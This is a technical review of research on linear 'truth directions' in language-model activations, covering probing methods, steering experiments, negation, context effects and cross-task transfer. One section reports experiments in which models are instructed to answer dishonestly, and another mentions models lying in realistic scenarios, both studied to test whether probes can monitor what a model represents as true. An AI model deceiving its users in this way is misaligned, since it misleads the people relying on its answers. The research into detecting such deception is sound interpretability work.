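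The methods are harder to compare because their pushes differ in size. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it moved the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by its own probe. For the mass-mean probe, this gives the full vector from one average to the other. For any other probe trained on the same data, the step is shorter, with a length equal to that of the mass-mean step multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In the toy example, the steps (2, 0) and (1, −1) have lengths of 2 and about 1.4. In thousands of dimensions, the angle can be much wider and the logistic regression step much shorter, so some of logistic regression's weakness in the table may come from a smaller push.

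In LLaMA-13B, the selected states cover layers 7 to 13, so the intervention adds the vector to the residual stream at each of seven layers, and its effect can accumulate. This may partly explain why some values exceed 1. The test shows that the answer depends on the position along θ, but it uses strengths that the model may rarely encounter in ordinary text.

### Why the mean difference might steer better

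A later experiment with a different kind of probe supports the idea that a direction can predict well and steer badly. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied regression probes, which predict a number instead of a true-or-false label. They compared ordinary regression with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Along each main axis of variation in the activations, the probe's weight is

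weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/*n*)

where *n* is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary regression has λ = 0, so it can give enormous weight to axes along which the activations barely vary.

Suppose one axis has variance 100 and covariance 5 with the target, while another has variance 0.01 and covariance 0.01. The ordinary weights are 0.05 and 1, so the low-variance axis gets twenty times the weight even though its correlation with the target is a fifth as strong. With λ/*n* = 1, the weights become about 0.05 and 0.01, and the probe relies mainly on the high-variance axis.

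Emneby and colleagues tested both probes on the birth years of 8,000 people in Llama-2-7B. They took the activation from one person's name, replaced its component along the probe's direction with the value from another person's name, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed accordingly. With the ordinary probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best ridge probe reduced it to 7.1. A direction trained to produce the right answers after a swap reduced it to 6.4. That direction was 26° from the ridge direction but 85° from the ordinary one.

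The penalty connects this result to mass-mean probing. As λ grows, the ridge direction approaches the covariance between the activations and the target. With true-or-false labels, that covariance is proportional to μ⁺ − μ⁻, the mass-mean direction. Logistic regression under the bell-curve assumptions is at the other extreme, because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ amounts to dividing by the variance along each axis. The same mechanism could explain why logistic regression steered so weakly in the 13B models, although Emneby and colleagues did not study truth or logistic probes. Their results also suggest that the mean difference may not be the best choice. In Llama-2-7B, steering improved as the penalty rose and then got worse, so the best direction was between the two extremes.

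### The puzzle of the "likely" direction

The mass-mean direction from "likely" changes the model's true/false judgments, although it was a control that should have failed. Its training data includes no facts, and it classifies true and false statements poorly. In the 2024 version, its NIEs in LLaMA-2-13B are 0.70 for turning false statements true and 0.54 for turning true statements false. With baseline gaps of −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones, an NIE of 0.70 would move the average false statement to +0.24, so the model would tend to call it true.

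Marks and Tegmark say the "likely" directions have a smaller effect than directions trained on true and false statements. That holds when both directions come from logistic regression, where "likely" has almost no effect in the 13B models, but it does not hold across the whole table. In the 2024 version, the mass-mean "likely" direction matches or beats several directions trained on truth. In the 2023 figures, it beats the logistic regression direction from cities in all four columns, and its 0.68 for LLaMA-2-13B is close to the 0.77 for the mass-mean direction from cities. Marks and Tegmark list the result as an open question.

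One possible explanation is that the model relies partly on plausibility when it labels a statement TRUE or FALSE. All of these interventions used affirmative translations, where probability and truth nearly coincide. If shifting an activation towards "probable text" makes the model more likely to answer TRUE, the shift will look like a truth intervention on this dataset. Repeating the interventions on the negated translations, where probability and truth mostly conflict, would help separate the two.

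It is also possible that the "likely" direction contains some truth mixed with a great deal else, since a vector can be a strong intervention even if it is nearly useless as a probe. Suppose that later layers use only the first number of an activation, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second number varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 10. Adding (2, 2) to a false statement's activation moves the first number from −1 to 1 and flips the answer completely. But used as a classifier, (2, 2) is right only about 54% of the time, because the second number varies so much more than the first.

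A proof by the research group EleutherAI makes this explanation more plausible. It covers the case where a researcher has labels for one concept but the model uses a different, correlated one, which it reads with weights β. If some linear rule with these weights predicts the researcher's labels even slightly better than a constant guess, then β has a positive dot product with the mean difference θ, so adding θ always pushes the model's concept in the expected direction. Only θ has this guarantee, because any other direction would push the concept the wrong way for some possible β.

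For "likely", the result means that adding the mean difference must raise the model's internal reading of truth if that reading is, on average, even slightly higher for probable endings than for improbable ones. The logistic regression direction from the same data has no such guarantee, which fits its near-zero effects. The proof covers only the sign of the change and does not explain why the change is so large. The accumulated pushes may have turned a small overlap with truth into a large effect. The 2023 table does not include a random vector of the same length, which would have shown how much of the effect any large push can produce.

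Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, found another sign that the "likely" dataset holds some information about truth. They computed mass-mean probes from it in layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, once with ordinary activations and once with "centroids", which summarize how a component's output would respond to small changes in its input. The centroid probes transferred better to the datasets of true and false statements. Walker and colleagues take this to mean that centroids capture the act of producing a truthful statement. The experiment measured only classification, so it doesn't explain the flips, but it suggests that the original "likely" probes had poor accuracy partly because they used ordinary activations, and not only because of their training data.

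This puzzle makes a high NIE weaker evidence that a direction represents truth. In the 13B model, the logistic regression direction from cities classifies well but steers weakly, while the mass-mean direction from "likely" classifies poorly but steers strongly. The mass-mean direction from cities and their negations classifies well and steers strongly, and the case that the model uses a truth direction depends on finding both properties in the same direction.

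### Causal tests in other models

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, ran a different causal test on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the mean difference ranked last among the methods tested. They cut off each statement just before the word that makes it true or false, as in "The city of Riga is in". They then shifted the activation at that point forward and backward along a truth direction and measured how the log probability changed for the correct ending ("Latvia") and for a random ending of the same length. They counted an effect only to the extent that the correct ending changed more than the random one.

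They also abbreviate their summary score, the normalized interaction effect, to NIE, but it measures that extra change relative to the noise in the data and is not comparable with the figures above. At the strongest setting, the mean difference scored 0.155. Their own probe, which uses every token in the sentence and allows for statements that are neither true nor false, scored 0.439. TTPD, a method from Lennart Bürger and colleagues that treats truth and negation as separate directions, scored 0.411.

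Researchers computed the mean-difference direction at the end of complete statements but applied it before the statement was complete, which partly disadvantages it in this test. That cannot be the whole explanation, since TTPD also trains on the last token. The task also differs, because Marks and Tegmark's model was judging a finished sentence, while these models were choosing how to finish one. A direction that controls how a model judges a statement may have less influence over which statement it writes, and influence over what it writes matters more for making answers truthful.

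It is also unclear how broad the training data should be. Marks and Tegmark got stronger effects by adding negations, but *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that directions specific to one domain steer better than a general one. It measured how much steering changed the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones. Where the model was already very confident in the correct answer, the domain-specific directions raised this preference by about 0.10, while the general direction lowered it by about 0.11. The domain-specific directions did not always help, and the one for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did more harm than the general direction.

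Another test of a direction is whether changing one statement affects statements that depend on it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) moved the activations of premises along the directions that probes had found, then measured where related hypotheses fell along the same directions. The premises' positions partly determined those of the hypotheses. This usefully complements the flip test because it measures another internal judgment instead of the word TRUE or FALSE. But context with no bearing on a sentence's truth also shifted its position considerably.

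### More than one direction can flip the answer

A successful flip does not show that only one direction works. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for others in five Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They used a method from research on how models refuse harmful requests. The method searches for a "concept cone", a set of vectors at right angles to one another such that any mixture of them with non-negative weights has the desired effect.

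They asked each model to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They then used gradient descent, the trial-and-adjust procedure that also trains neural networks, to find vectors that met three goals:

- adding the vector to a false statement's activations makes the model answer "Yes"
- removing the component along the vector from a true statement's activations makes it answer "No"
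- removing that component barely changes the model's responses to unrelated instructions

For each cone they drew 64 random mixtures of its vectors and measured the answer switching rate, the percentage of correct answers that became incorrect after the intervention:

| Dimensions of the cone | Gemma 2B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 100 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
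| two | 100 | 45.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| three | 53.7 | 67.2 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 |
| four | 43.1 | 78.9 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 |
| five | 27.1 | 65.3 | 100 | 97.3 | 100 |

In the three larger models, nearly every mixture from a five-dimensional cone flipped the answers. The two smaller models had one or two reliable dimensions, and adding more made the results much worse. Side effects were small in the four models for which Yu and colleagues report them. On unrelated instructions, the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution shifted, was between 0.026 and 0.045, below their limit of 0.1.

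They also compared the cones with the mean difference between true and false statements. In Gemma 9B, only one vector in each cone overlapped with the mean difference, with a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 (an angle of about 77 to 83 degrees). Yu and colleagues conclude that the mean difference captures just one part of a larger truth subspace. The remaining vectors had cosines of around 10⁻⁹, but this is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it appears, because the search itself seems to have kept those vectors at right angles to the mean difference. Two random directions in Gemma 9B's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.017, which is millions of times larger.

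The vectors also may not all represent truth. A direction meaning "answer Yes" would meet the same goals, since adding it produces "Yes" and removing it produces "No". The interventions worked best at the final token, 60–75% of the way through the model, where it may already be preparing its answer. However, changing the answer words to "true" and "false" made no significant difference, and models with unrestricted output sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein". The vectors were therefore not tied to particular English words, but they could still encode agreement in general.

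Marks and Tegmark's directions are less open to this objection because they come from statements with no question attached, and the interventions take place at the end of the statement, before the request for a verdict. Marks and Tegmark also computed the directions by simple subtraction, without using the model's answers. Yu and colleagues selected their vectors for flipping answers, so their search was designed to produce a high switching rate. Their experiments show that several directions can change the verdict, but the model may not use all of them when it judges an unaltered statement.

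## What else a truth direction might be tracking

Adding a direction to a model's activations can flip its answer even if the direction does not represent truth. In simple statements about cities, the true ones also name places that belong together, resemble sentences from the training data, and say things nearly everyone would accept. To tell which property a direction tracks, researchers need sentences that have one of these properties but not the others. Inserting "not" is the easiest way to make such sentences, and it has given the clearest results.

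### Negation and a second vector

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, a paper presented at NeurIPS in 2024, explain why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. In models including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, they found that true and false statements separate within a plane, which two vectors span. An activation *x* is roughly

*x* = μ + τ*t*_G + τ*p* *t*_P

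Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p*, the polarity, is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The contribution of the general truth direction, *t*_G, depends only on whether the statement is true. The contribution of *t*_P also changes sign with polarity, so it is positive for true affirmative statements and false negated ones. Marks and Tegmark attributed that pattern to "close association", and the two papers may well be describing the same feature.

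Subtracting false from true gives 2(*t*_G + *t*_P) for affirmative statements and 2(*t*_G − *t*_P) for negated ones. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements scores activations along *t*_G + *t*_P. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is proportional to

(*t*_G + *t*_P) · (*t*_G − *t*_P) = |*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²

Because the cross terms cancel, the probe gets negations backwards whenever *t*_P is longer than *t*_G, regardless of the angle between them. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels *t*_P and leaves a multiple of *t*_G.

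Bürger and colleagues built their classifier, TTPD, on the general direction. It also uses a direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences, so the cut-off between true and false can differ for each type. The published paper reports 94% accuracy on simple statements. Bürger and colleagues also report 93.8% on lies that a model told in 52 scenarios that were more realistic, although an earlier abstract gave 82%. The simple-statement figure is more dependable because it hardly changed between versions.

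In July 2026, Vicidomini tested the two-vector account on Qwen2.5-1.5B, writing each fact in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false). The affirmative truth direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but ranked negated ones backwards. Its cosine with the negated truth direction was −0.415. If *t*_G and *t*_P are at right angles, this cosine implies that *t*_P is about 1.55 times as long as *t*_G, and the formula above then predicts the reversed ranking.

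Vicidomini also searched for the main direction of difference between true and false sentences without labelling which ones were negated. At layer 15, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with *t*_P and only 0.157 with *t*_G. Searching for the largest difference between true and false sentences can therefore find *t*_P instead of *t*_G, even when the data include both affirmative and negated sentences.

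This polarity test covers only one small model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that some models lack a consistent truth direction and more capable models handle negation better. Poulis and colleagues found the two vectors equally strong only partway through the model.

A direction that handles negation correctly can't be tracking association alone, but it could be tracking another property that "not" reverses along with truth. One such property is whether people believe the sentence, because adding "not" to a sentence that everyone believes usually produces one that everyone rejects.

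### Familiar wording

A model might distinguish true from false only in sentences that look like its training data. Marks and Tegmark's control for text probability does not rule this out, because a direction can represent truth and still work only on familiar wording.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, made statements look less familiar by adding typos and stray punctuation, rearranging sentences into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and machine-translating them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the truth value. They applied these changes to four datasets, including TruthfulQA and Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, and trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

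They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log probability per token. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and a higher value means that the model gives the text's tokens lower probabilities on average. This measure is indirect, but for the OLMo models, whose training data are public, it closely tracked how often the word sequences appeared in those data.

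Earlier tests trained a probe on one kind of sentence and applied it to another. Haller and colleagues instead trained a new probe on each altered dataset, so training on cleaner text could not explain a poor result. A poor result meant that training could no longer find a direction that separated true from false statements as well as before.

For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC on the original Azaria and Mitchell statements was at least 0.96, and it fell as perplexity rose. It fell more steeply when the researchers asked the model directly whether a statement was true than when they used a probe. AUROC fell in all four datasets, though how steeply varied greatly by model. It fell most steeply for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, and barely fell for Gemma-3-4B.

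The reported slopes are hard to interpret beyond that. Haller and colleagues call them standardized, but with a single predictor a fully standardized slope equals the correlation, so it can't go below −1. They report −1.53 for the 70B model. For MMLU, a set of exam questions, they report −1.76 in one place and −0.53 in another.

The fall is also weaker evidence against a truth direction than it may seem. If typos make the name of a city unreadable, the model can't work out whether the sentence is true, and even a perfect truth feature would have nothing to represent. To show that a direction tracks familiarity rather than truth, researchers would have to find that it scores familiar falsehoods as true or unfamiliar truths as false. Haller and colleagues instead measured how well true and false statements separated within each altered dataset.

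Familiarity alone also doesn't explain some of their results. Translation hurt the probes more than noise did, although it did not measurably raise perplexity. Topics with lower perplexity were not consistently more robust. Negation affected neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the nonlinear probe, a small neural network. This partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann, whose probes failed on negated sentences, because it suggests that the information was there but their probes had learned the wrong way to read it.

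Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases, which they considered hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. Users are much more likely to reword a question than to write in the style of Yoda, so the size of the problem in ordinary use remains uncertain.

### What the preceding text says

Models usually process a sentence as part of a longer text, so a truth direction might track whether the sentence follows from that text rather than whether it is true of the world. For example, "In New York, days are shortest in December" is true, but it might come after a claim that December is not in New York's winter. That claim should affect where the sentence falls along the direction only if the direction tracks what follows from the text.

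Stefan Schouten and colleagues, in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, distinguish three kinds of belief that a probe might be reading:

- A *prior* belief ignores the preceding text.
- A *conditional* belief takes the text at its word. If the text denies a supporting premise, the hypothesis should become less probable or stay the same.
- A *marginal* belief depends on the model's own view of the premise, so it makes no difference whether the text affirms or denies it.

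They tested this with school science questions from the EntailmentBank dataset. Each prompt labels a premise "correct" or "incorrect" and then does the same for a proposed answer, and the probe reads the activation at the closing full stop. The following figures come from an earlier draft of the paper and may differ from those in the published version.

In Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained without premises gave answers an average probability of 0.50 when no premise preceded them. When the premises supported the answer, the average was 0.78 if the text called the premises correct and 0.59 if it called them incorrect. When they contradicted the answer, the averages were 0.24 and 0.41, respectively. The premises are true facts about the world, so a model relying on its own knowledge would have given the same probability whether the text called them correct or incorrect. The probe's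 output was therefore closer to a conditional belief than to a prior or marginal one.

Schouten and colleagues also used captions of pictures that the model could not see. The model could not have learned in training whether a sentence like "The children are wet" was true. But the mass-mean probe, again trained without premises, gave such sentences an average of 0.60 after a caption that supported them and 0.39 after one that contradicted them. This evidence is weaker than that from the science questions because the sentences' wording partly reveals their labels. One probe that did not respond to the captions still reached 63% accuracy.

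Irrelevant text changed the probes' output, which should not happen if the direction tracked only what follows from the text. On the science questions, an unrelated premise changed the logistic regression probe's output about 90% as much as a relevant one did, and a premise made of random letters changed it about as much as a relevant one. For the mass-mean probe, the figures were 79% and 68%. Training with premises reduced these figures to about 50–60%. The scores ignore whether the probability rose or fell, so some of this effect may be random variation that would cancel out over many examples.

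Training a model to follow instructions may make it rely more on the text it is given. After instruction tuning, the probe's output in the later layers of OLMo-7B depended more on whether the text affirmed or denied a premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when it would otherwise represent them as false.

Their experiment on moving premises along a truth direction also helps with a problem in Marks and Tegmark's flip test, which used pushes of different sizes for different methods. Here every push had the same length, and logistic regression still had less effect than the mean difference. The effects were modest, the largest being a drop of about ten percentage points in the probability of an answer that the premises supported.

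### Instructions to lie

A probe might also be reading what the model is about to say. When a model answers honestly, its judgement and its answer are the same, so researchers have to get it to answer falsely. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, gave models a factual statement and asked for "True" or "False". One prompt described an honest assistant and asked for a correct assessment, another described a dishonest assistant and asked for an incorrect one, and a neutral prompt did neither. On simple affirmative statements, the percentages of correct answers were:

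| Model | Neutral | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 97.1 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.2 | 99.5 | 60.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.1 | 95.0 | 49.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1 | 97.9 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.0 | 96.1 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6 | 97.1 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.0 | 93.6 | 59.8 |

When Long and colleagues instructed models to deceive, only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B reversed most of their answers, and the researchers examined the activations of these two. Mistral-7B's answers barely changed, although the researchers write that all the models readily followed the instruction.

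For each prompt, Long and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token before the answer to predict the "True" or "False" that the instruction called for. The probes did well under all three prompts, and their accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The researchers infer that the factual signal is still present whatever the instruction, and that later layers only select the opposite word, though they note that probes can't establish this causally.

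The probe results don't really distinguish between these possibilities. Under the dishonest prompt, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so changing the sign of a probe's weights turns a probe for one into a probe for the other. A probe would therefore be accurate whether the model still represents the truth at that layer or already represents its false answer instead. A better test would train a probe under the honest prompt and apply it, unchanged, to activations under the dishonest one. The probe would be tracking the model's judgement if it still labelled true statements as true, and the model's answer if its labels reversed.

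Long and colleagues also compared activations using sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B, the features under the honest and dishonest prompts diverged sharply around layers 10 to 15, while those under the honest and neutral prompts stayed close. This fits poorly with the idea that deception only changes the model's choice of word in its late layers. However, the dishonest prompt contains words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly", and some of the divergence may reflect the meaning of those words.

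The lies in Bürger and colleagues' 52 scenarios are better evidence that a truth direction can track something other than what a model says. They trained their classifier on plain statements, but it usually classified the model's own lies as false. If the direction tracked only the model's willingness to assert something, the classifier should have marked those lies as true.

A prompt can change the truth direction without mentioning lying. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements placed after the question "Is the following correct?" The two versions gave truth directions with low cosine similarity, and probes trained on the plain statements did not transfer well to the versions with the question. Anyone using a truth probe to monitor a model would therefore have to test it on the kind of prompt the model will receive.

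### When does an internal state count as a belief?

These results are often described as showing what a model "believes", and Levinstein and Herrmann have asked what would justify that word. They reject the argument that a system trained to predict text can't have beliefs. Keeping track of what is true, they point out, may help it predict. But they also require a belief to guide what the system does, and they consider it largely an empirical question whether a model has such states.

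In a later article, Herrmann and Levinstein set out four standards for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate about facts the model can be expected to have learned, and coherent, so that it does not mark both a statement and its negation as true. It should also work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it. Meeting all four is harder than meeting the first alone, which a probe can do by exploiting almost any property that accompanies truth.

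Schouten and colleagues argue that a probe must give coherent outputs to reveal a belief. Coherence requires, among other things, that a direction handle negation and stay the same when random letters precede a sentence. The flip experiments are evidence that models use these directions, at least when judging a finished sentence.

Researchers can argue in two ways that a model may have beliefs even if it fails such a test. The first is to blame the probe, as Haller and colleagues do for the failures on negation, since a better probe might recover a coherent representation from the same activations. But if researchers may replace the probe after every failure, no result could count against the model having beliefs. The second is to question how much coherence belief requires. People's judgements also shift with irrelevant context, and nobody concludes that people have no beliefs. On this view,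 coherence is a matter of degree, and the probe results show how far a model falls short of full coherence but not how much coherence is enough for belief. The philosopher David Chalmers has endorsed explaining models in terms of attitudes such as belief, a program called propositional interpretability. Truth probes are an obvious tool for this program if they can meet standards of this kind.

### Widely believed, or possible to check

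Marks and Tegmark conceded that they could not rule out the possibility that their direction might represent "commonly believed" or "verifiable" instead of "true". Coherence does little to help rule out these alternatives. What most people believe about simple facts is about as coherent as the facts themselves.

A useful test needs statements on which truth and popular belief disagree, as the arithmetic for negation shows. Suppose that a model represents truth along a vector *t* and popular belief along another vector *b*. For facts about cities, popular opinion is right, so the vector from false statements to true ones is 2(*t* + *b*). Adding more statements about cities, or their negations, can't separate *t* from *b*. For misconceptions, where the popular answer is false, the vector is 2(*t* − *b*). If a probe trained on cities were applied to misconceptions, the gap between its scores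 for true and popular answers would therefore be proportional to |*t*|² − |*b*|². It would rank the true answers higher if *t* were longer and the popular ones higher if *b* were longer.

Training a probe on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, as Li and colleagues did, does not show whether a direction learned from statements about cities would favor true answers or popular false ones. Haller and colleagues also trained probes on TruthfulQA, and in Llama-3.1-8B the AUROC on the original questions was at least 0.75. The activations therefore contain something that separates the true answers from the popular false ones. That could be a representation of truth or a cue specific to this benchmark, such as the cautious phrasing of many of its true answers.

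Vicidomini comes closer by fitting a single direction to a mixture of TruthfulQA and CounterFact. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this direction had an AUROC of 0.638, compared with 0.841 for a probe that could use the whole activation. On CounterFact alone, the gap was much smaller (0.792 compared with 0.854). A large popular-belief component would produce this pattern, because *b* would point in opposite directions in the two datasets. But the datasets also differ in format and subject, and Vicidomini attributes the gap to truth directions that vary with the kind of fact.

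"Verifiable" is harder to separate from "true", because a model can represent a statement as true only if it has some basis for it. Either "Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday" or its negation is true, but nobody knows which, and no probe could be expected to find out. Even so, a direction that represents how likely a statement is to be true should place this one in the middle, whereas a direction that represents whether a statement has been confirmed should place it with the false statements, which haven't been confirmed either.

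### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad studied this case by adding a third class to true and false, for statements whose truth the model has no way of knowing, such as a claim about the location of an invented town. Across three datasets, they found a third signal in the activations, distinct from the signals for truth and falsehood. If the model used a single scale from false to true, these statements would fall in the middle and need no signal of their own. The result therefore fits neither of the two predictions neatly.

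Ordinary facts that a model does not know raise the same problem. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed 32% of 200 CounterFact prompts, which is a lower limit on what it knows because it had only eight tokens to answer. The activations of true and false statements overlapped heavily on CounterFact as a whole, but a single direction separated them with an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model could complete correctly. Vicidomini concludes that a model's knowledge affects how much of its truth signal lies along one direction, and reports that the gap between a single direction and a full probe narrows as knowledge increases within each family of models.

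Vicidomini's measurements on 14 models support this only in part. The two Llama-3.2 models fit the pattern, as the gap fell from 0.141 with knowledge of 36% of the facts to 0.118 with knowledge of 42%. But the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B had slightly less knowledge than the base version and a far smaller gap, at 0.007 compared with 0.098. In the Granite family, the gap widened slightly as knowledge rose from 26% to 34%. It is safer to conclude that truth is easier to read for facts within a model's knowledge than to conclude that knowledge determines how many directions truth occupies.

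Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the signals for truth and falsehood are not always mirror images. A two-way probe has to treat them as if they were, because its score for "false" is one minus its score for "true". A low score for "true" can therefore mean that the model represents the statement as false, or only that it does not represent it as true. A probe used to catch errors may thus flag a correct but obscure fact along with a falsehood.

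## One truth direction or many: how far probes carry over between tasks

Marks and Tegmark's probes carried over from number comparisons to Spanish translations, but both datasets consist of short, plain statements. To catch errors in everyday use, a probe would have to work on exam questions, summaries and calculations unlike anything in its training data. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether a single direction can do this, partly because some probe text they supply to the model, while others probe answers the model has written itself.

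### Training on many tasks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) began *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* by confirming that a probe trained on one dataset can fail badly on others. They trained probes for Llama-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA alone, then tested them on eight other datasets. Accuracy fell from 82% to 54% for logistic regression and from 77% to 51%, barely better than guessing, for the mass-mean probe. Asking the model directly whether each answer was right was 63% accurate on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets.

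They then tried more varied training data. They gathered 49 datasets covering 17 types of task, trained on 41 of them, and kept three types of task entirely for testing: short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completion. To decide where to read the activations, they trained a small probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads. They kept the best one or two heads for each training dataset and joined those heads' outputs into one long vector for the final probe. (The "hyperplane" in their title is the flat boundary that any linear probe draws between true and false.)

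On the unseen types of task, logistic regression reached 69% and the mass-mean probe 70%. Two simpler baselines scored lower, with 65% for asking the model and 61% for a classifier that used only the probability of the answer. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, while adding new types of task generally raised accuracy. So the TruthfulQA probes had probably failed because their data lacked variety, not because they had too little of it. The mass-mean probe beat the better baseline by 13 percentage points in Mistral-7B but by only one in Llama-2-13B-chat.

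Some of the shared signal may come from the way Liu and colleagues made their false answers. Where a dataset had only correct answers, they usually asked GPT-4-turbo to write convincing wrong ones, so a probe could have learned to recognize GPT-4's style across many datasets. When they fine-tuned the whole model on data that included the test datasets, it scored 96% and 99% on the two summarization datasets, which is suspiciously high for a 7-billion-parameter model checking facts. The mass-mean probe's 83% on SciQ science questions is safer evidence because SciQ has its own wrong options, but asking the model did almost as well (82%).

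In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Yuntai Bao and colleagues got broad transfer from much narrower training data. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements about six topics, both affirmative and negated. The probes also worked on conjunctions, disjunctions, trivia questions, exam questions from MMLU and questions about a passage in the prompt. When the researchers gave the model random weights, the AUROC of probes on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the structure the probes detected came from the model's training and not from the probes.

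On MMLU, probes trained on the simple statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. This may be because the MMLU probes overfit, since they had only about 4,000 training examples, spread over 57 subjects, for activations of 4,096 numbers. The transferred probes were also somewhat useful for filtering the model's answers. On trivia questions, 55% of the model's answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct.

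Bao and colleagues found that more capable models handle negation better. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones about the same topic. The probes failed on all six topics in LLaMA-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar because 0.5 is chance level.

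### Errors in the model's own answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions freely, then labelled each answer right or wrong. Their ten datasets included trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense puzzles. Probes worked best on the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token to the answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85.

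They then tested each probe on the other nine datasets. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence for a shared direction because a baseline that doesn't use the activations usually did at least as well. This baseline is the lowest score that the model's output layer gave to any token in the answer, which is low when the model was unsure of at least one word. The probes rarely beat it, even though the researchers counted a probe that ranked answers backwards as if it had ranked them correctly. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as trivia and questions about film roles. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many "skill-specific" mechanisms for truthfulness.

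A probe that ties with the baseline may still use different information, since two classifiers can both have an AUROC of 0.7 and make different mistakes. Combining their scores would help test this, because the combination should beat the baseline alone only if the probe adds information the baseline lacks.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) also used models' own answers, but compared the probes' directions directly, across seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. In Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The directions for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two general-knowledge datasets, had a cosine similarity above 0.7, and probes transferred well between them. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59.

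"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for some of these results. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and even 0.3 would be a clear sign that two probes had something in common, since random directions in a space this large are expected to have a cosine of only 0.02 or so. Azizian and colleagues also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and most pairs then shared less than 15% of the activation values they used. But when several values carry the same information, such a penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and which one it keeps can differ between datasets by chance.

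Their experiments on combined training are harder to dismiss. For each task, they trained a probe on the other six, and it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the task itself. They also used labels from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum of the directions from the six single-task probes, but this still fell short. A more flexible classifier, made of 16 small neural networks, only matched a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

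Azizian and colleagues' findings are closer to those of Liu and colleagues than the two titles suggest. In Liu and colleagues' tests, logistic regression reached 79% when its training data included the test datasets and 69% when the data came from other types of task. Both groups found that training on other tasks recovers part of the signal but not all of it. Liu and colleagues compared this result with simpler methods and saw support for a universal boundary, while Azizian and colleagues compared it with a probe made for the task and saw separate geometries.

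Probes miss part of the signal on unfamiliar tasks, which makes it hard to set a reliable cut-off for accepting answers. Azizian and colleagues tried to set cut-offs so that a probe would accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unfamiliar task. With an ordinary cut-off, it accepted 34% on average, and much more on some tasks. Their most cautious method lowered the average to 9%, but accepted only 24% of correct answers.

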